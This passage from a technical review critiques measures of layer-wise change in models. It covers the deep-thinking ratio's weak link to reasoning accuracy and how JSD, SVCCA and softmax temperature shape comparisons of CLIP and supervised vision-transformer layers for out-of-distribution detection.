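Grouping also hides how weak a relationship may be for individual responses. If accuracy rises from 60% to 64% in one-point steps across five evenly spaced groups, the correlation between group and accuracy is exactly 1, but the correlation between a response's group and whether it is correct is only about 0.03.

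The evidence that the JSD-based deep-thinking ratio is somewhat related to accuracy is stronger than the evidence that JSD is the best measure. Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.687, and 12 of the 32 values exceeded 0.88, compared with about one expected by chance. But negative token count, which scores shorter responses higher, averaged 0.594 and had a higher correlation than the ratio in 12 of the 32 cases.

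The ratio is hard to interpret as effort because responses differ in length. In the printed example, the wrong response has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, while the correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 710. The groups also appear to pool responses to all questions. If they do, the correlation could arise because easy questions lead to short, correct responses with high ratios.

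The relationship reverses between settings of one model. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-120B from low to medium to high, accuracy rose but the deep-thinking ratio fell. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens instead of more layers, and caution against comparing ratios between models or settings.

Selecting among responses to the same question avoids the problem of easy questions. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratios over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. For two models on four benchmarks, accuracy was 0 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a vote over all 48 responses, and the method needed about half as many tokens. The gains are small (AIME has only 30 questions, so two points is less than one question). They tried this only with JSD. Repeating the selection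 with KL divergence and cosine would be a better test of the three measures than a correlation over five groups.

### Divergence and SVCCA in vision transformers

The choice of measure can also reverse which kind of model appears to have more similar layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the intermediate layers of image models help detect images unlike the training data. The models included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and standard vision transformers trained on labelled images. For each model, they compared layers by SVCCA on the hidden states and by the JSD between the class probabilities decoded at each layer. They also recorded how often two layers had the same top class.

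SVCCA similarity between layers falls faster with distance in CLIP than in the supervised models. However, many pairs of CLIP layers predict the same top class, especially in the smaller CLIP transformers, whereas in the supervised models most of this agreement is between layers that are close together. The supervised models therefore look more redundant than CLIP under SVCCA but less redundant under top-class agreement.

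Both patterns can be accurate. SVCCA ignores rotation, so supervised layers could score as similar because they hold much the same information, even if rotation between layers makes the fixed classification head produce different outputs at each depth. CLIP's representations could change a lot between layers in directions that hardly affect which class is chosen.

The JSD heatmaps are harder to compare with SVCCA because Meza De la Jara and colleagues gave each model its own colour scale to bring out the variation within it. A bright cell for CLIP may therefore represent a smaller divergence than a dark cell for a supervised model. The heatmaps can show where predictions change within a model, but not which model's predictions change most.

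Top-class agreement doesn't determine the JSD either, because early layers can have low agreement and a JSD close to zero. The early layers of the supervised models give nearly uniform probabilities over the classes. If two layers each give a different class a probability of 0.002 and spread the rest evenly over the other 999, they disagree on the top class, but their JSD is only about 0.0002 nats.

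For CLIP, the JSD also depends on the softmax temperature, which is set outside the layers. CLIP scores a class by the cosine between the image's vector and the vector for the class name, divides the scores by the temperature, and applies a softmax. Suppose two classes have cosines of 0.25 and 0.20 at one layer and the reverse at another. With a temperature of 1, which Meza De la Jara and colleagues used in their main detection experiments, the JSD between the layers is 0.0003 nats. With a temperature of 0.01, which they mention for a larger CLIP model, it is 0.65 nats, close to the maximum. The temperature doesn't affect the top class at each layer or the SVCCA. With a JSD threshold of 0.5, the same prediction would therefore count as settled at a temperature of 1 and unsettled at 0.01.

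Meza De la Jara and colleagues argue that combining layers works best when their representations differ but their predictions agree. Averaging detection scores over selected layers helped two of the smaller CLIP transformers detect unfamiliar images. At a setting that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 45.6% to 29.0% in one and from 42.3% to 30.7% in the other. Averaging made almost no difference in the larger ViT-L/14 (37.2% to 37.1%), whose layers agreed less on the top class. These results fit the argument, but the researchers developed it from these same models, so it needs a test on other models.
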